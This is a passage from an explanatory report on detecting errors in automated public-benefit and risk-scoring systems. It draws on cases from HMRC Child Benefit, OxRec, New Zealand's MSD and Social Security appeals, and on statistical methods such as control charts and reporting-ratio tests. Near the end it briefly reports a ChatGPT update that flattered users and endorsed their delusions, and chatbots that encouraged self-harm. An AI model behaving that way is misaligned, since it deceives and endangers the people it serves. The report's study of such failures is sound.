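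Images and free text have no ready-made columns to combine, so researchers group cases by similarity. They test their methods on groups they already know to be error-prone. To score a method, they often take the ten cases it most confidently assigns to a group and calculate the share that belong there. The method in Yu, Zou and colleagues' *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) beat three earlier ones on a standard benchmark but scored only 47% to 61%.

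*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models that first identify features a person can name, such as a bird's size, and then use those features to classify an image. The method groups errors by the features most responsible for them, which also helps explain what went wrong. It scored 78% to 100% on different sets of images. But it depends on complete and accurate labels for the features, and a benefits agency would have to create these for its letters and medical reports.

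Yu and colleagues point out that even the tests measure success only against groups that somebody has already labelled, so finding a pattern that nobody recorded cannot count as a success. An agency faces the same limit when it searches only the columns in its database.

A person then has to work out what the cases in a group have in common, and this can go wrong too. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023), people who saw the same group of images formed different ideas about what the model got wrong. Even when their description fit most of the images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on all images that fit it. An analyst who suspects that four-weekly pay is causing errors should therefore test the idea on new cases, for example by entering two invented claims that differ only in how often the employer pays.

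## Would monitoring have caught real failures earlier?

All of these methods look good on the running example, whose flaw and cause were both invented. Documented failures are a harder test, but hindsight can make the test too easy. Anyone who already knows what went wrong can search the records for a figure that would have revealed it, and will usually find one. A fairer test uses only the information the agency had at the time and counts false alarms as well as the true one.

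### Child Benefit and the missing payroll check

About 6.9 million families in the UK receive Child Benefit, and a claimant who moves abroad usually loses the right to it. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority that pays the benefit, had no reliable way of learning that someone had left. The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how HMRC tried to fix this in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office, the interior ministry, checked claimants against airline passenger records and told HMRC which ones seemed to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks.

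HMRC knew that the flight records were unreliable. Because they showed who intended to fly, they could suggest that someone had left the UK when that person had cancelled at the last minute. They could also miss the return of someone who flew out and came home by ferry. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked up each claimant in the payroll records that employers send to HMRC, and removed 12% of the matches because the person was evidently still working in the UK. After a few other checks, HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656 claimants, suspended their payments immediately and asked for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible.

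HMRC expanded the exercise in August 2025, with three main changes:

- It moved the payroll check from the start of an enquiry to the end. The experienced staff it had planned to use were delayed, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them.
- It sent people who had travelled to the European Economic Area a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, in place of a six-page one.
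- The travel data now covered absences over the previous five years instead of the previous 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants who matched had stayed about the same.

By the end of October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended payments in all of them. By April 2026 it had confirmed 38% of these claimants as ineligible and 37% as eligible. It had cleared another 22% with a simplified payroll check that it brought back in late October, and the rest were undecided. On the same basis, 54% of the pilot's matches were ineligible. The National Audit Office warns that the two stages are hard to compare, and HMRC attributes the lower figure to letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

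HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making. Staff suspended each payment manually, using guidance, and weighed the evidence before ending anyone's entitlement. But a match that the remaining checks did not rule out led to a suspension before the claimant could reply, so the matching largely determined each suspension, even if a person carried it out.

Many of the suspensions were justified, and none was a final ruling. The clearest repeated error was limited to 5,327 people, whom HMRC stopped paying even though payroll records it already held indicated that they were working in the UK.

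### A control chart of the calls

During the rollout, HMRC tracked how many claims were compliant and how much money it had saved. It had no targets for claimants' experience, but it counted their calls and could look at complaints. Complaints about Child Benefit did not rise, but that count covered all claims, and the people under enquiry were only about 0.3% of the families receiving the benefit. A steep rise in complaints among them could easily have been too small to notice in the total.

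Calls rose from 74 in the first week of September to 2,798 in the week of 20 October. The total alone proves little, because the number of enquiries was also growing and HMRC expected more calls. The National Audit Office therefore divided the calls by the number of active enquiries. Its weekly figures are enough to calculate control limits, though it did not draw them itself.

The first two weeks of the rollout produced only 15 calls, probably because few letters had arrived, so the baseline is the six weeks from 11 August. The pooled rate for those weeks is 6.4 calls per 100 active enquiries. The last column shows where each week falls relative to limits that assume the rate varies only by chance.

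| Week starting | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls | Calls per 100 active enquiries | Against chance limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 9.8 | Above |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9.2 | Above |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 6.6 | Inside |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 4.8 | Inside |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8.0 | Inside |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4.3 | Below |
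| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 7.7 | Above |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13.0 | Above |
| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 11.9 | Above |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 12.8 | Above |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 12.9 | Above |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16.0 | Above |

The rate exceeds the upper limit in the week of 22 September, about three weeks before HMRC noticed a problem. But three of the six baseline weeks also fell outside the limits, which makes this result less convincing. Calls vary for ordinary reasons, such as a batch of letters arriving on the same day or one worried claimant ringing four times. A manager who had already looked into two false alarms in August might well have ignored the September alarm.

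Limits based on how much the weekly rates actually varied are more realistic. The six baseline rates have an average of 7.1 and a standard deviation of 2.3. A common pair of rules raises an alarm if one week is more than three standard deviations above the average (here, 13.9), or if two weeks out of three are more than two standard deviations above it (11.6). The weeks of 29 September and 6 October both exceed 11.6, so the second week sets off the alarm.

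HMRC realised around mid-October that it needed to act, so the chart would have given at most about a week's warning.

A week mattered because HMRC was opening enquiries so quickly. After the week of 6 October it opened another 10,582 enquiries. About 370 of these involved no immediate suspension, leaving roughly 10,200 suspensions, or 43% of the total. If the people suspended were like the rest, about 6,000 of them were eligible.

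An alarm would not have prevented all of those suspensions. HMRC took about two weeks to stop opening enquiries after it noticed the problem, and it suspended more than 5,600 people's payments from 20 October onwards. If it had taken as long to respond to the chart, it would have stopped about a week earlier and avoided roughly 5,000 suspensions. Quicker action in October would have helped about as much as quicker detection.

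### How much depends on the choice of chart

An analyst setting up this chart in August would have had to choose a baseline, a rule and a way of measuring calls without knowing what was coming. Several reasonable choices give quite different results.

| Chart | Week of first alarm |
|---|---|
| Limits that assume pure chance | 11 August, in the baseline itself |
| The same limits, widened 3.6 times to fit the baseline | 29 September |
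| Observed weekly spread, two weeks out of three | 6 October |
| The same, with the first two weeks added to the baseline | 13 October |
| Cumulative-sum chart using the observed spread | 13 October |
| Observed weekly spread, one week above three standard deviations | 27 October |
| Calls per enquiry opened the week before, either rule | None by the end of October |

The second chart assumes the rate becomes steadier as the number of enquiries grows, while those based on the observed spread assume it does not. Six weeks of data is too little to show which is right. The last chart, of calls per new enquiry, is as sensible as the others because people tend to ring soon after a letter arrives. But that ratio had varied so much in August and September that October's figures did not stand out.

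Even the alarm on 6 October only narrowly crossed the threshold, at 11.9 against 11.6. With only six weeks of data, the true standard deviation could plausibly be between 1.4 and 5.5, and at the top of that range October would look normal. Anyone who tried all seven charts today and reported only the second would make monitoring seem much better than it was.

None of these charts could have identified the dropped payroll check as the cause. HMRC had stopped doing the check before the baseline began, so the baseline already included the effects of dropping it. A rise in calls might equally have come from the longer form, or from people ringing back because nobody had dealt with their first call. At best, the alarm would have prompted someone to look at the files.

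### What a sample of 200 would have shown

A small audit would probably have helped more than any chart of the calls. HMRC had opened only 1,999 enquiries by mid-September, then opened between 1,400 and 5,200 a week. Before speeding up, it could have asked an experienced officer to run the old payroll check on 200 of those first claimants.

The pilot suggested that the check would clear about 25 of the first claimants. If they resembled everyone HMRC later checked, it would have cleared about 45, four standard deviations more. Some of the difference arises because the later check was simpler and more generous, but even 25 would have been a good reason to pause. Restoring the check at that point would have spared nearly 4,900 of the 5,327 people it eventually cleared.

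Choosing this indicator relies less on hindsight than choosing the call chart does, because HMRC had used the check itself, knew how many people it removed, and had just dropped it. HMRC could have foreseen trouble without monitoring by applying the pilot's rate to 23,794 matches, which gives about 3,000 people whom the check would have removed. Its internal auditors later found that it had not formally assessed the risk.

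The longer look-back is different because nobody at HMRC knew it had changed. A routine summary of each incoming file, including its earliest and latest dates, would have revealed absences from years before the pilot's limit. Instead, HMRC was reassured by the steady match rate. A period five times as long might have been expected to produce more matches, so the steady rate was perhaps also a warning, though this is much easier to see now.

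Some of the errors left contradictions in the records. HMRC opened enquiries about children who were born after the absence in question, and the longer look-back made this more likely. A program could have compared the child's date of birth with the date of the absence in every case. HMRC now removes these cases before it contacts anyone.

Travellers from Northern Ireland could have been a known-answer test. If a woman in Belfast flies to Spain, flies back to Dublin and drives home across the open land border, the travel data records her departure but not her return. HMRC knew that the data had gaps on these routes, yet it still investigated people living in Northern Ireland. Its chief executive later told a parliamentary committee that 744 of the 826 people investigated there were eligible (Marks, 2026). That is 90%, compared with about 60% elsewhere.

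If Northern Ireland had the same share of enquiries in the pilot, HMRC would have had about 127 cases from there in 2024. That would have been enough to reveal a difference of this size, if the pilot had one and someone had separated the results by region. But region is only one of many ways to divide the claimants, and an analyst in 2024 might have started with age, nationality or family size.

### Reading the results too early

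Waiting for the outcomes of the enquiries would not have helped before the expansion. According to Marks, HMRC began deciding cases in October, when it had already been opening thousands of enquiries a week. The first outcomes were also misleading:

| Month | Cases closed so far | Share found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,000 | 19% |
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| December 2025 | 13,800 | 8% |
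| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
| February 2026 | 23,300 | 41% |
| July 2026 | 23,700 | 39% |

The share of closed cases in which the suspension was a mistake depended mainly on the order in which HMRC worked through them. Eligible people's cases closed first, because HMRC restored thousands of payments automatically and let people confirm their residence by telephone. Most ineligible cases closed in January and February. An analyst looking at closed cases in November might therefore have concluded that more than nine in ten suspensions were mistakes.

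A sounder method is to group enquiries by the week they began, follow each group for the same length of time, and report undecided cases separately. Even then, HMRC would have needed months to learn the final rate.

HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026 with the payroll check restored and no immediate suspensions. At first it opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week, and a separate team checked the handling of every case. At that pace, a fault that went unnoticed for an extra week would affect 50 people instead of 5,000. By late July HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, finding almost half of those claims ineligible. Marks presents this as evidence that the exercise still finds many ineligible claims. That may well be right, but most of the cases were still open, so the share could again change a great deal.

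### One calculation in 2018

The Dutch probation tool OxRec shows how little work an early check can take. Its main defects were swapped formulas for detained and non-detained people and a wrong parameter for drug problems. Both had been in the software since 2018, so a control chart of its scores would have had no change to detect.

A known-answer test on one invented person outside detention could have exposed the swap before the first officer used the tool. The differences were often large enough to see. In the Inspectorate's simulation for *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the tool underestimated general reoffending for 75% of the combinations of answers, by an average of 4.9 percentage points. Where it overestimated, the average error was 6.2 points. These figures also include the effect of two variables that the Dutch version deliberately left out, so the tester's hand calculation would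 have had to omit them too.

The choice of test person still mattered, because two of the defects cancelled each other out for someone detained for less than six months. A tester who made up a man with four months in detention and no drug problem would have got the correct answer and might have approved the software.

Testing OxRec on six invented people would have prevented these errors. Two would have had no detention, two less than six months and two more than six months, with one person in each pair having a drug problem. A tester could have chosen these cases without knowing about the defects, because detention, the six-month limit and drug use all change the calculation. The test would have taken an afternoon and, at the rate officers used OxRec in 2023 and 2024, prevented about 43,500 faulty estimates a year.

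The two-year predictions couldn't have been checked against outcomes before 2020. The one-year estimates could have been checked in 2019, but that check could still have missed the swap, because the swap raised one group's estimates and lowered the other's.

Detention status is an obvious way to divide the cases, since OxRec has separate formulas for the two groups, but an analyst would still have had to check each group separately. Otherwise, the errors might have cancelled out in the total.

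Researchers had compared the model's predictions with Dutch outcomes when the probation services adopted it. They found that it overestimated the risk, so the developer applied the same downward adjustment to everyone's estimate. The study tested only the model, so it could not show whether the probation services' software followed it. The adjustment also could not correct errors that made some estimates too high and others too low.

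The study also reported the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks people. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The model's AUC was 0.68, where 0.5 is no better than chance. If an error raises or lowers a whole group's scores without changing their order, the AUC within that group stays the same, so measuring it every year might not have revealed the swap.

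The Inspectorate recommended that the probation services both validate their tools periodically and verify that the software is correct, including after every change.

### New Zealand's winter payments

In New Zealand, a staff member noticed the problem almost immediately. The government pays pensioners a Winter Energy Payment to help with heating. From March 2026, a new law required many people on other support to confirm their circumstances every year, and the Ministry of Social Development (MSD) suspended their support if they did not respond in time. According to the bill's explanatory note, automated decision-making would administer parts of these reviews (reported in News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut but the ministry says some*, 2026).

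MSD had assumed that pensioners would keep the winter payment whatever happened in the review, but the law did not guarantee this. Pensioners who also received another payment, such as a disability allowance, could therefore lose both. MSD's *Findings of review into suspension of some payments* (2026) gives the number affected as 16,270.

The payments began on 28 April. Waatea News' *MSD KNEW WITHIN TWO DAYS* reports that on 30 April a staff member asked why some people under review had lost their payments. Staff, clients and MPs' offices asked more questions over the next three months and were told each time that the system was working as intended under the law. Senior leaders learned the extent of the problem on 13 August, 15 weeks after the first question. By then, an average of roughly 1,000 people a week had been losing the payment.

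So that employee needed only one case to ask the right question, and monitoring could have prompted it at most two days earlier. But monitoring might have alerted senior leaders sooner. A weekly count of stopped payments, by type of payment and type of client, would have shown thousands of pensioners losing money that MSD believed the review could not affect, and nobody would have had to guess in advance which payment would go wrong. Whoever received the count might still have replied that the system was following the law. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026) reports that the ministry's own review called that answer "technically correct". Robodebt, too, continued after people inside the government knew what was wrong with it.

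A test before the launch would have caught the error only if the tester took the expected answers from the policy. The software did what the law required, so a test based on the text of the law would have passed. A tester who shared MSD's assumption would have expected the winter payment to continue and noticed when it stopped. The test case would also have needed a date in winter. The law took effect eight weeks before the winter payments began, so the live system had none to stop until then.

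The same reviews produced a second error that simple monitoring could have caught early. MSD expected a third of the people who replied to report a change in their circumstances, which staff would have to assess, but about 80% did. Staff fell behind, and MSD suspended payments to people whose completed forms were in the backlog. This affected 2,460 people on a main benefit, who were owed an average of $390, and 11,990 people on supplementary support. Some people were in both groups.

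The first 50 replies could have shown that the forecast was wrong. MSD would have expected about 17 of them to report a change. At the eventual rate, about 40 would have done so, which is seven standard deviations more. Early replies may differ from later ones, so the exact figure would have been unreliable, but the workload was clearly going to be much heavier than planned. Comparing a forecast with the first results is an obvious check after a launch, and it requires no knowledge of what later went wrong.

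Counting the people harmed was much harder. The Spinoff reported in August that MSD could not say how many people had missed payments, because the information was in individual client files. Staff eventually read about 51,000 files one at a time. A monitoring team would have had the same difficulty in May, since the ministry's reporting systems could not easily distinguish people who had never replied from people whose replies were waiting.

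MSD already did one form of aggregate monitoring, measuring its accuracy each year on a representative sample. In 2023/24 it assessed only 77.6% of clients' entitlements correctly, against a target of at least 95%, according to McCulloch's *Almost a quarter of beneficiaries paid incorrectly*. An annual figure would have come too late for a payment that lasts one winter, and it does not show which rule is causing the mistakes. If the auditors had applied the new law as written, they would also have marked the stopped winter payments as correct.

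In its first year, the same benefit had the opposite problem, with payments going to people who were not eligible. RNZ's *Some MSD energy payments unlawful, inquiry finds* (2019) describes a report from the Auditor-General's office that MSD had paid people in subsidised residential care and people who had been abroad for more than four weeks, although Parliament had excluded both groups. A chart of calls would probably not have shown this error, because people who receive a heating payment by mistake have much less reason to ring than pensioners who lose one.

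## Using appeals and complaints as a warning signal

Calls, complaints and appeals cost an agency little to collect, and they come from people who know facts about their own cases that the agency may lack. Political scientists have long defended supervision based on complaints for similar reasons. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress regularly inspects some of an agency's work, whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, it gives citizens and interest groups ways to report trouble and investigates when they do. The paper argues that fire alarms are more efficient, so a Congress that seldom inspects an agency may still be supervising it.

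An appeal alerts an agency to a possible error when an affected person objects, whereas a random audit looks for errors without waiting for a complaint. Appeals can warn the agency about its program as a whole only if somebody collects and compares them.

### The reporting ratio

Drug regulators have the same problem. Doctors and patients send them reports of suspected side effects, and a single report proves little, because people who take a drug also fall ill for other reasons. Analysts therefore use the proportional reporting ratio:

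[a/(a + b)] ÷ [c/(c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link a drug to a particular reaction, and b is the number of other reports about that drug. The same counts for all other drugs are c and d. If 20 of the 100 reports about a drug mention liver damage, and 500 of the 10,000 reports about other drugs do, the ratio is 20% ÷ 5%, or 4.

Drug regulators often compare reports with other reports because they don't know how many people took each drug. A benefits agency knows who claimed, so it can compare a group's share of appeals with its share of claims. In the running example, 50 appeals come from the coding flaw. If four-weekly earners also bring 2% of the other 650 appeals, in line with their share of claims, that adds 13.

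| | Four-weekly earners | Everyone else | Four-weekly share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 63 (a) | 637 (b) | 9% |
| Claims | 2,000 (c) | 98,000 (d) | 2% |

The ratio is 9% ÷ 2%, or 4.5. If pay interval were unrelated to appeals, the agency would expect about 14 appeals from this group, with a standard deviation of 3.7, so chance does not plausibly explain the 63 it received.

The signal is strong even though only 5% of the people harmed by the flaw appeal. With 14 appeals from those 1,000 people, the ratio would still be about 2. A clerk with a spreadsheet could find a flaw that produced 14 appeals a year, but if those appeals were spread among 50 reviewers, each reviewer would almost certainly miss it.

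The agency can also apply the drug regulators' formula to the reasons for successful appeals. In the figures used earlier, 52 of the 56 four-weekly earners who won had a wrong income figure, compared with 98 of the 294 other winners. The first proportion is 2.8 times the second, so the programmers should look at how the program calculates income.

### What a high ratio implies about harm

A group can file more than its share of reports because the system harms it more often, or because its members are more likely to report harm when it happens. For instance, a trade union might help four-weekly earners with their appeals. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) shows what an analyst can conclude about harm by making an explicit assumption about reporting.

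The analyst starts with a reference population of everyone who could have been harmed, such as all applicants for a loan, and must know what share of it each group makes up. Groups can overlap, so one person may count as a woman, as someone under 25 and as a woman under 25. People who believe the system has harmed them send in reports one at a time, though some are mistaken. For each group, the analyst tests whether its share of the reports is more than β times its share of the population, where β is a number chosen in advance.

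Let ρ be the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed, and let ρ<sub>G</sub> be the same figure within group G. Suppose ρ<sub>G</sub> is at most b times ρ. Then:

relative risk of G ≥ β/b

The relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. It equals the group's reporting rate divided by the average reporting rate, multiplied by ρ/ρ<sub>G</sub>. By Bayes' rule, the first factor equals the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population, which is at least β. The second factor is at least 1/b, which gives the result.

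In the running example, an analyst might assume that four-weekly earners file at most twice as many appeals per harmed person as the average claimant. If the observed ratio of 4.5 is exact, the program then harms them at least 2.25 times as often as average. The true figure is about 12.5, because the program wrongly refuses half of them but only 4% of all claimants. The lower bound is so far below the true figure because people harmed by the flaw seldom appeal.

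A second formula gives the group's actual rate of harm. It needs the reporting rate of harmed members and that of unharmed members, each divided by the average reporting rate in the whole population. Call these γ<sub>T</sub> and γ<sub>F</sub>. If γ<sub>T</sub> is the larger:

rate of harm in G ≥ (β − γ<sub>F</sub>)/(γ<sub>T</sub> − γ<sub>F</sub>)

Across the whole caseload, 0.7% of claimants appeal. Among four-weekly earners, 5% of those harmed by the flaw appeal and about 1.3% of the others do, which makes γ<sub>T</sub> about 7.1 and γ<sub>F</sub> about 1.9. Substituting 4.5 for β gives (4.5 − 1.9)/(7.1 − 1.9), or 50%, which is correct. But an agency could know those two reporting rates only if it already knew who was harmed. In practice, the formula is more useful for estimating how unusual people's reporting habits would have to be to explain the ratio if there were no harm.

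### Testing as reports arrive

An analyst who repeats an ordinary significance test after every new report will eventually get a false alarm. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which keep the overall chance of a false alarm below a set limit however often the analyst tests.

One of their tests works like a series of bets against the assumption that a group's share of reports is no more than β times its share of the population, μ. The analyst begins with an imaginary $1 for each group. After every report, the money is multiplied by:

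1 + λ(x − βμ)

Here x is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 otherwise. The stake λ lies between 0 and 1, and the full method adjusts it as reports come in. If the group is not overrepresented, the bets make no profit on average, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $1,000 is at most 1 in 1,000. With m groups and an acceptable false alarm rate of α, the analyst raises an alarm when any group's money reaches m/α.

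Suppose our agency tests 200 groups with β set at 2 and a false alarm rate of 10%, so the alarm sounds at $2,000. For four-weekly earners, βμ is 0.04. If the stake stays at 1, each appeal from the group multiplies the money by 1.96 and every other appeal multiplies it by 0.96. If 9% of appeals come from the group, the money reaches $2,000 after about 325 appeals, or 24 weeks. Doubling the number of groups would raise the alarm level to $4,000 but add only about 30 appeals to the wait, because the money grows exponentially.

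Another test simply counts the group's reports. After t reports, it raises an alarm if the count exceeds:

tβμ + C√(2.07t × ln[m(2 + log<sub>2</sub>t)²/α])

The first term is the largest expected count if the group is not overrepresented, and the second allows for chance and repeated checks of the data. Setting C at ½ guarantees the false alarm rate, but the test then needs about 2,650 appeals in our example, or nearly four years' worth. Setting C at √(βμ(1 − βμ)) cuts this to about 390, but the guarantee is then only approximate and may fail when there are few reports.

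A random audit of 500 files would probably reveal the same group sooner. Pooled appeals are still worth testing because the agency receives them anyway and can test them every day.

### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which takes voluntary reports from patients and compulsory ones from manufacturers and health workers. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2 and accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. Running the reports through in the order in which they arrived in 2021 gave these results:

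| Test | Men aged 18 to 29 flagged | Boys aged 12 to 17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Count, approximate guarantee | 34 reports, 22 February | 256 reports, 10 May |
| Betting | 61 reports, 23 March | 241 reports, 8 May |
| Count, full guarantee | 69 reports, 28 March | 530 reports, 30 May |

Later medical studies confirmed that young men had the highest risk. The boys' dates are later partly because regulators did not authorise the vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May.

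This result is impressive, but the researchers had the benefit of hindsight because they looked only at myocarditis, which they already knew to be the problem. They suggest that case studies published in early 2021 could have led an analyst to the same choice, which is reasonable for spring but less certain for February. They also had to estimate the number of vaccinated young men by multiplying the share of vaccinated people who were young by the share who were male.

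Their second trial used mortgage applications made to three large American lenders in 2019. Journalists had already found racial disparities in approvals of such loans. The researchers defined harm as being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. Nobody had collected reports from these applicants, so the researchers simulated reports in three ways and tested 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. The table gives averages for the betting test over 100 simulated sequences.

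| Who reports | Reports needed with β = 1.2 | True relative risk of the first group flagged | Reports needed with β = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly refused applicants with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 |
| Every refused applicant | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 |
| Mainly refused applicants with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 |

The test found groups with a raised risk even when most reports came from people whose refusals did not count as harm. The approximate count test was less reliable. When β was 1.6 and most reports came from people with poor finances, the first group it flagged was barely harmed, with an average relative risk of 1.05.

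A group can have a raised relative risk here even if lenders treat equally healthy applicants alike, because the measure divides the number of financially healthy people refused by the size of the whole group. Suppose lenders refuse 10% of financially healthy applicants in every group. If 60% of one group and 30% of another are financially healthy, the rates of harm are 6% and 3%. Investigators can use an alarm to decide which group to examine, but they then need to compare similar applicants to determine whether a lender discriminated.

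In the mortgage figures, raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 protects against a group that reports 50% more readily than average, but it multiplies the number of reports needed by 11 to 26. Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which their tests allow without extra false alarms.

### Making someone act on the pattern

VAERS is also the main model for a broader proposal. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) argues that organisations should set up similar schemes for AI systems. People affected by a particular system would report bad experiences, and an administrator would analyse the reports together as they came in. The administrator would decide beforehand which results would trigger action. For a vaccine, an unusually high rate of one side effect might lead officials to collect more data or warn the public.

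Dai and colleagues contrast VAERS, which was designed to find patterns across reports, with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was designed to settle individual complaints. The bureau, which regulates lenders, sends each complaint to the bank concerned, and the bank has to reply. Academics have found worrying trends in the database, but Dai and colleagues know of no case in which patterns in it led to enforcement or new laws.

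The scheme's effectiveness depends partly on who runs it. The company that operates a system knows when it changed the software and can reverse the change, but it can also ignore or conceal the results. An outside group can go to the press or the courts, but it sees only the reports and often runs out of money. FairFare pools ride-hailing drivers' pay records to show whether companies underpay them, and its findings influenced legislation. UberCheats, an earlier browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

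### Lawyers who compare their clients

People sometimes pool cases without any formal scheme. After Idaho changed how it set care budgets in 2011, the state's legal aid office received many calls from people who did not know why their budgets had fallen, according to Landau and colleagues. Because one office took the calls, its lawyers could see that the cases were alike, and the calls led to the class action that exposed the state's formula. But a legal aid office can notice such a pattern only among people who get through to it, and Arkansas has one legal aid lawyer for every 18,000 people poor enough to qualify.

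DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives larger grants to students who live away from their parents. It used a risk score to choose which of these students to investigate for falsely claiming to have moved out. In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about the students they had defended in these cases and found that, of several hundred clients, about 97% had a migration background.

That figure alone could not show that DUO had chosen students unfairly, because the journalists knew the backgrounds of the lawyers' clients but not those of all grant recipients or of everyone DUO investigated. Still, even if half of all recipients had a migration background, the share among the lawyers' clients would have been almost twice as high. The score used the type of course, the student's age and the distance to the parents' home, which all differ between ethnic groups, though it did not use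 ethnicity itself. An official investigation concluded that the checks had discriminated indirectly, and the education minister apologised in March 2024. A later analysis with data from the national statistics office confirmed that DUO had selected students of non-European background more often.

### Social Security's records of its own mistakes

The US Social Security Administration has used appeals data more systematically. Its Appeals Council hears the last appeal within the agency against decisions on disability benefits. *A Government Success Story* (Ray and Lubbers, 2015) explains that council members saw the same kinds of mistake year after year. They sent cases back to the judges responsible, but the judges kept making the same mistakes. The members could not get policies changed either, because their knowledge was anecdotal. The council's analysts described each case in free text,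 so the mistakes were hard to count.

In March 2008 the council introduced software in which analysts answered structured questions about each decision. The questions followed a decision tree covering about 2,000 possible outcomes of a claim. By 2015 there were more than 500 questions, but analysts answered only those relevant to the case. From March 2009 staff also recorded why federal courts had sent cases back.

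*Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency used these records. Staff compared types of error across courts and hearing offices using heat maps, tables in which darker shading marks a more frequent reason for sending cases back. This helped them find the policies that caused the most mistakes. They also reviewed the work of particular judges in detail and found that nearly all the errors were unintentional. Judges had developed shortcuts that skipped some of the required steps but usually still led to an acceptable decision. These shortcuts produced systematic errors, much as a faulty program does. The agency trained judges on the most common errors and made hundreds of changes to its procedural manual.

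The council also recognised that claimants rarely appeal awards, so from 2010 its staff examined between 3,500 and 7,100 randomly chosen cases a year, mostly awards that nobody had appealed. McCubbins and Schwartz call this kind of active checking "police patrol" oversight, as distinct from "fire alarm" oversight, which relies on complaints.

It is hard to say how much the data improved decisions, partly because Ray, who co-wrote both accounts, was a senior judge on the council and helped design the software. Glaze and colleagues report that each staff member completed 161 cases in 2017, compared with 94 in 2009, but this measures speed rather than accuracy, and the council also introduced productivity targets and faster training during those years. The records still show that an agency can learn from appeals it already hears without changing the law or giving claimants a new right.

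### When the reports mislead

The number of reports means little unless we know how many people were exposed to the system. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out that a count of AI incidents depends on how often each use causes harm, how many people use the system, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. They recommend estimating harm and exposure separately, and drawing no conclusion when there is too little evidence to estimate either.

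Their own example shows how unstable raw counts can be. They searched a public database, built largely from news reports, for conversations in which chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm among American users. They found 2 cases for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all of the increase came from a few entries that each described many users, so the two figures do not measure the same thing.

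A benefits agency has better information about exposure but must keep it up to date. Suppose the program has no flaw, and several large employers switch to four-weekly pay, which raises the group's share of claims from 2% to 6%. Its share of appeals will also rise to about 6%. An analyst who still uses the old share of claims will calculate a ratio of 3 and send programmers to look for a fault that does not exist.

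Publicity also distorts the figures. If a newspaper advises people on four-weekly pay to challenge their decisions, many whose claims were rightly refused will appeal, and the ratio will rise although the program has not changed. Problems that make good stories also attract far more reports than dull ones. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after releasing it, when users were widely sharing examples on social media of the chatbot flattering them and endorsing their delusions. Dai and colleagues doubt that reports of a fault affecting a small group in an unremarkable way would spread like this.

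An agency can reduce the effect of unfounded appeals by counting only successful ones. In the running example, four-weekly earners bring 56 of the 350 successful appeals, or 16%, and the ratio rises from 4.5 to 8. However, this works only if reviewers recognise the error. If they copy the program's income figure, they will reject all 50 appeals caused by the flaw. Four-weekly earners will then bring 6 of 300 successful appeals, and the ratio will be 1. The ratio for all appeals will still be 4.5, so the agency should calculate both ratios. A large gap between them may mean that a group is complaining without cause, or that the reviewers are making the same mistake as the program.

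Some groups, such as people the program overpays, hardly report at all. Because the tests look for groups with too many reports, a badly harmed group that rarely reports will look safer than average. A complaint count for a whole service can also hide a problem in a small part of it, as happened with Child Benefit.

Comparing groups also fails when a flaw harms everyone equally. If a program underpays every claimant by 2%, no group will file more than its share of appeals, so every ratio will be close to 1. Total appeals might rise, but few claimants would notice such a small shortfall.

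Flaws that no individual can perceive are the hardest to find through complaints. In 2025, Babic and colleagues examined the US Food and Drug Administration's database of reports on faulty medical devices and concluded that it captures faults in AI devices poorly. The reports suit events that somebody can describe, such as a pump stopping or a patient being hurt. They are much less suited to a model that becomes less accurate as the patient population changes, or that works worse for one group than another. A doctor who sees such a model miss a tumour cannot tell whether the model has deteriorated, because even a good model misses some.

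The patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study had even less to report, because nobody had refused them anything. Collecting more reports from them would not have revealed the bias.

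## Who has a duty to look for patterns

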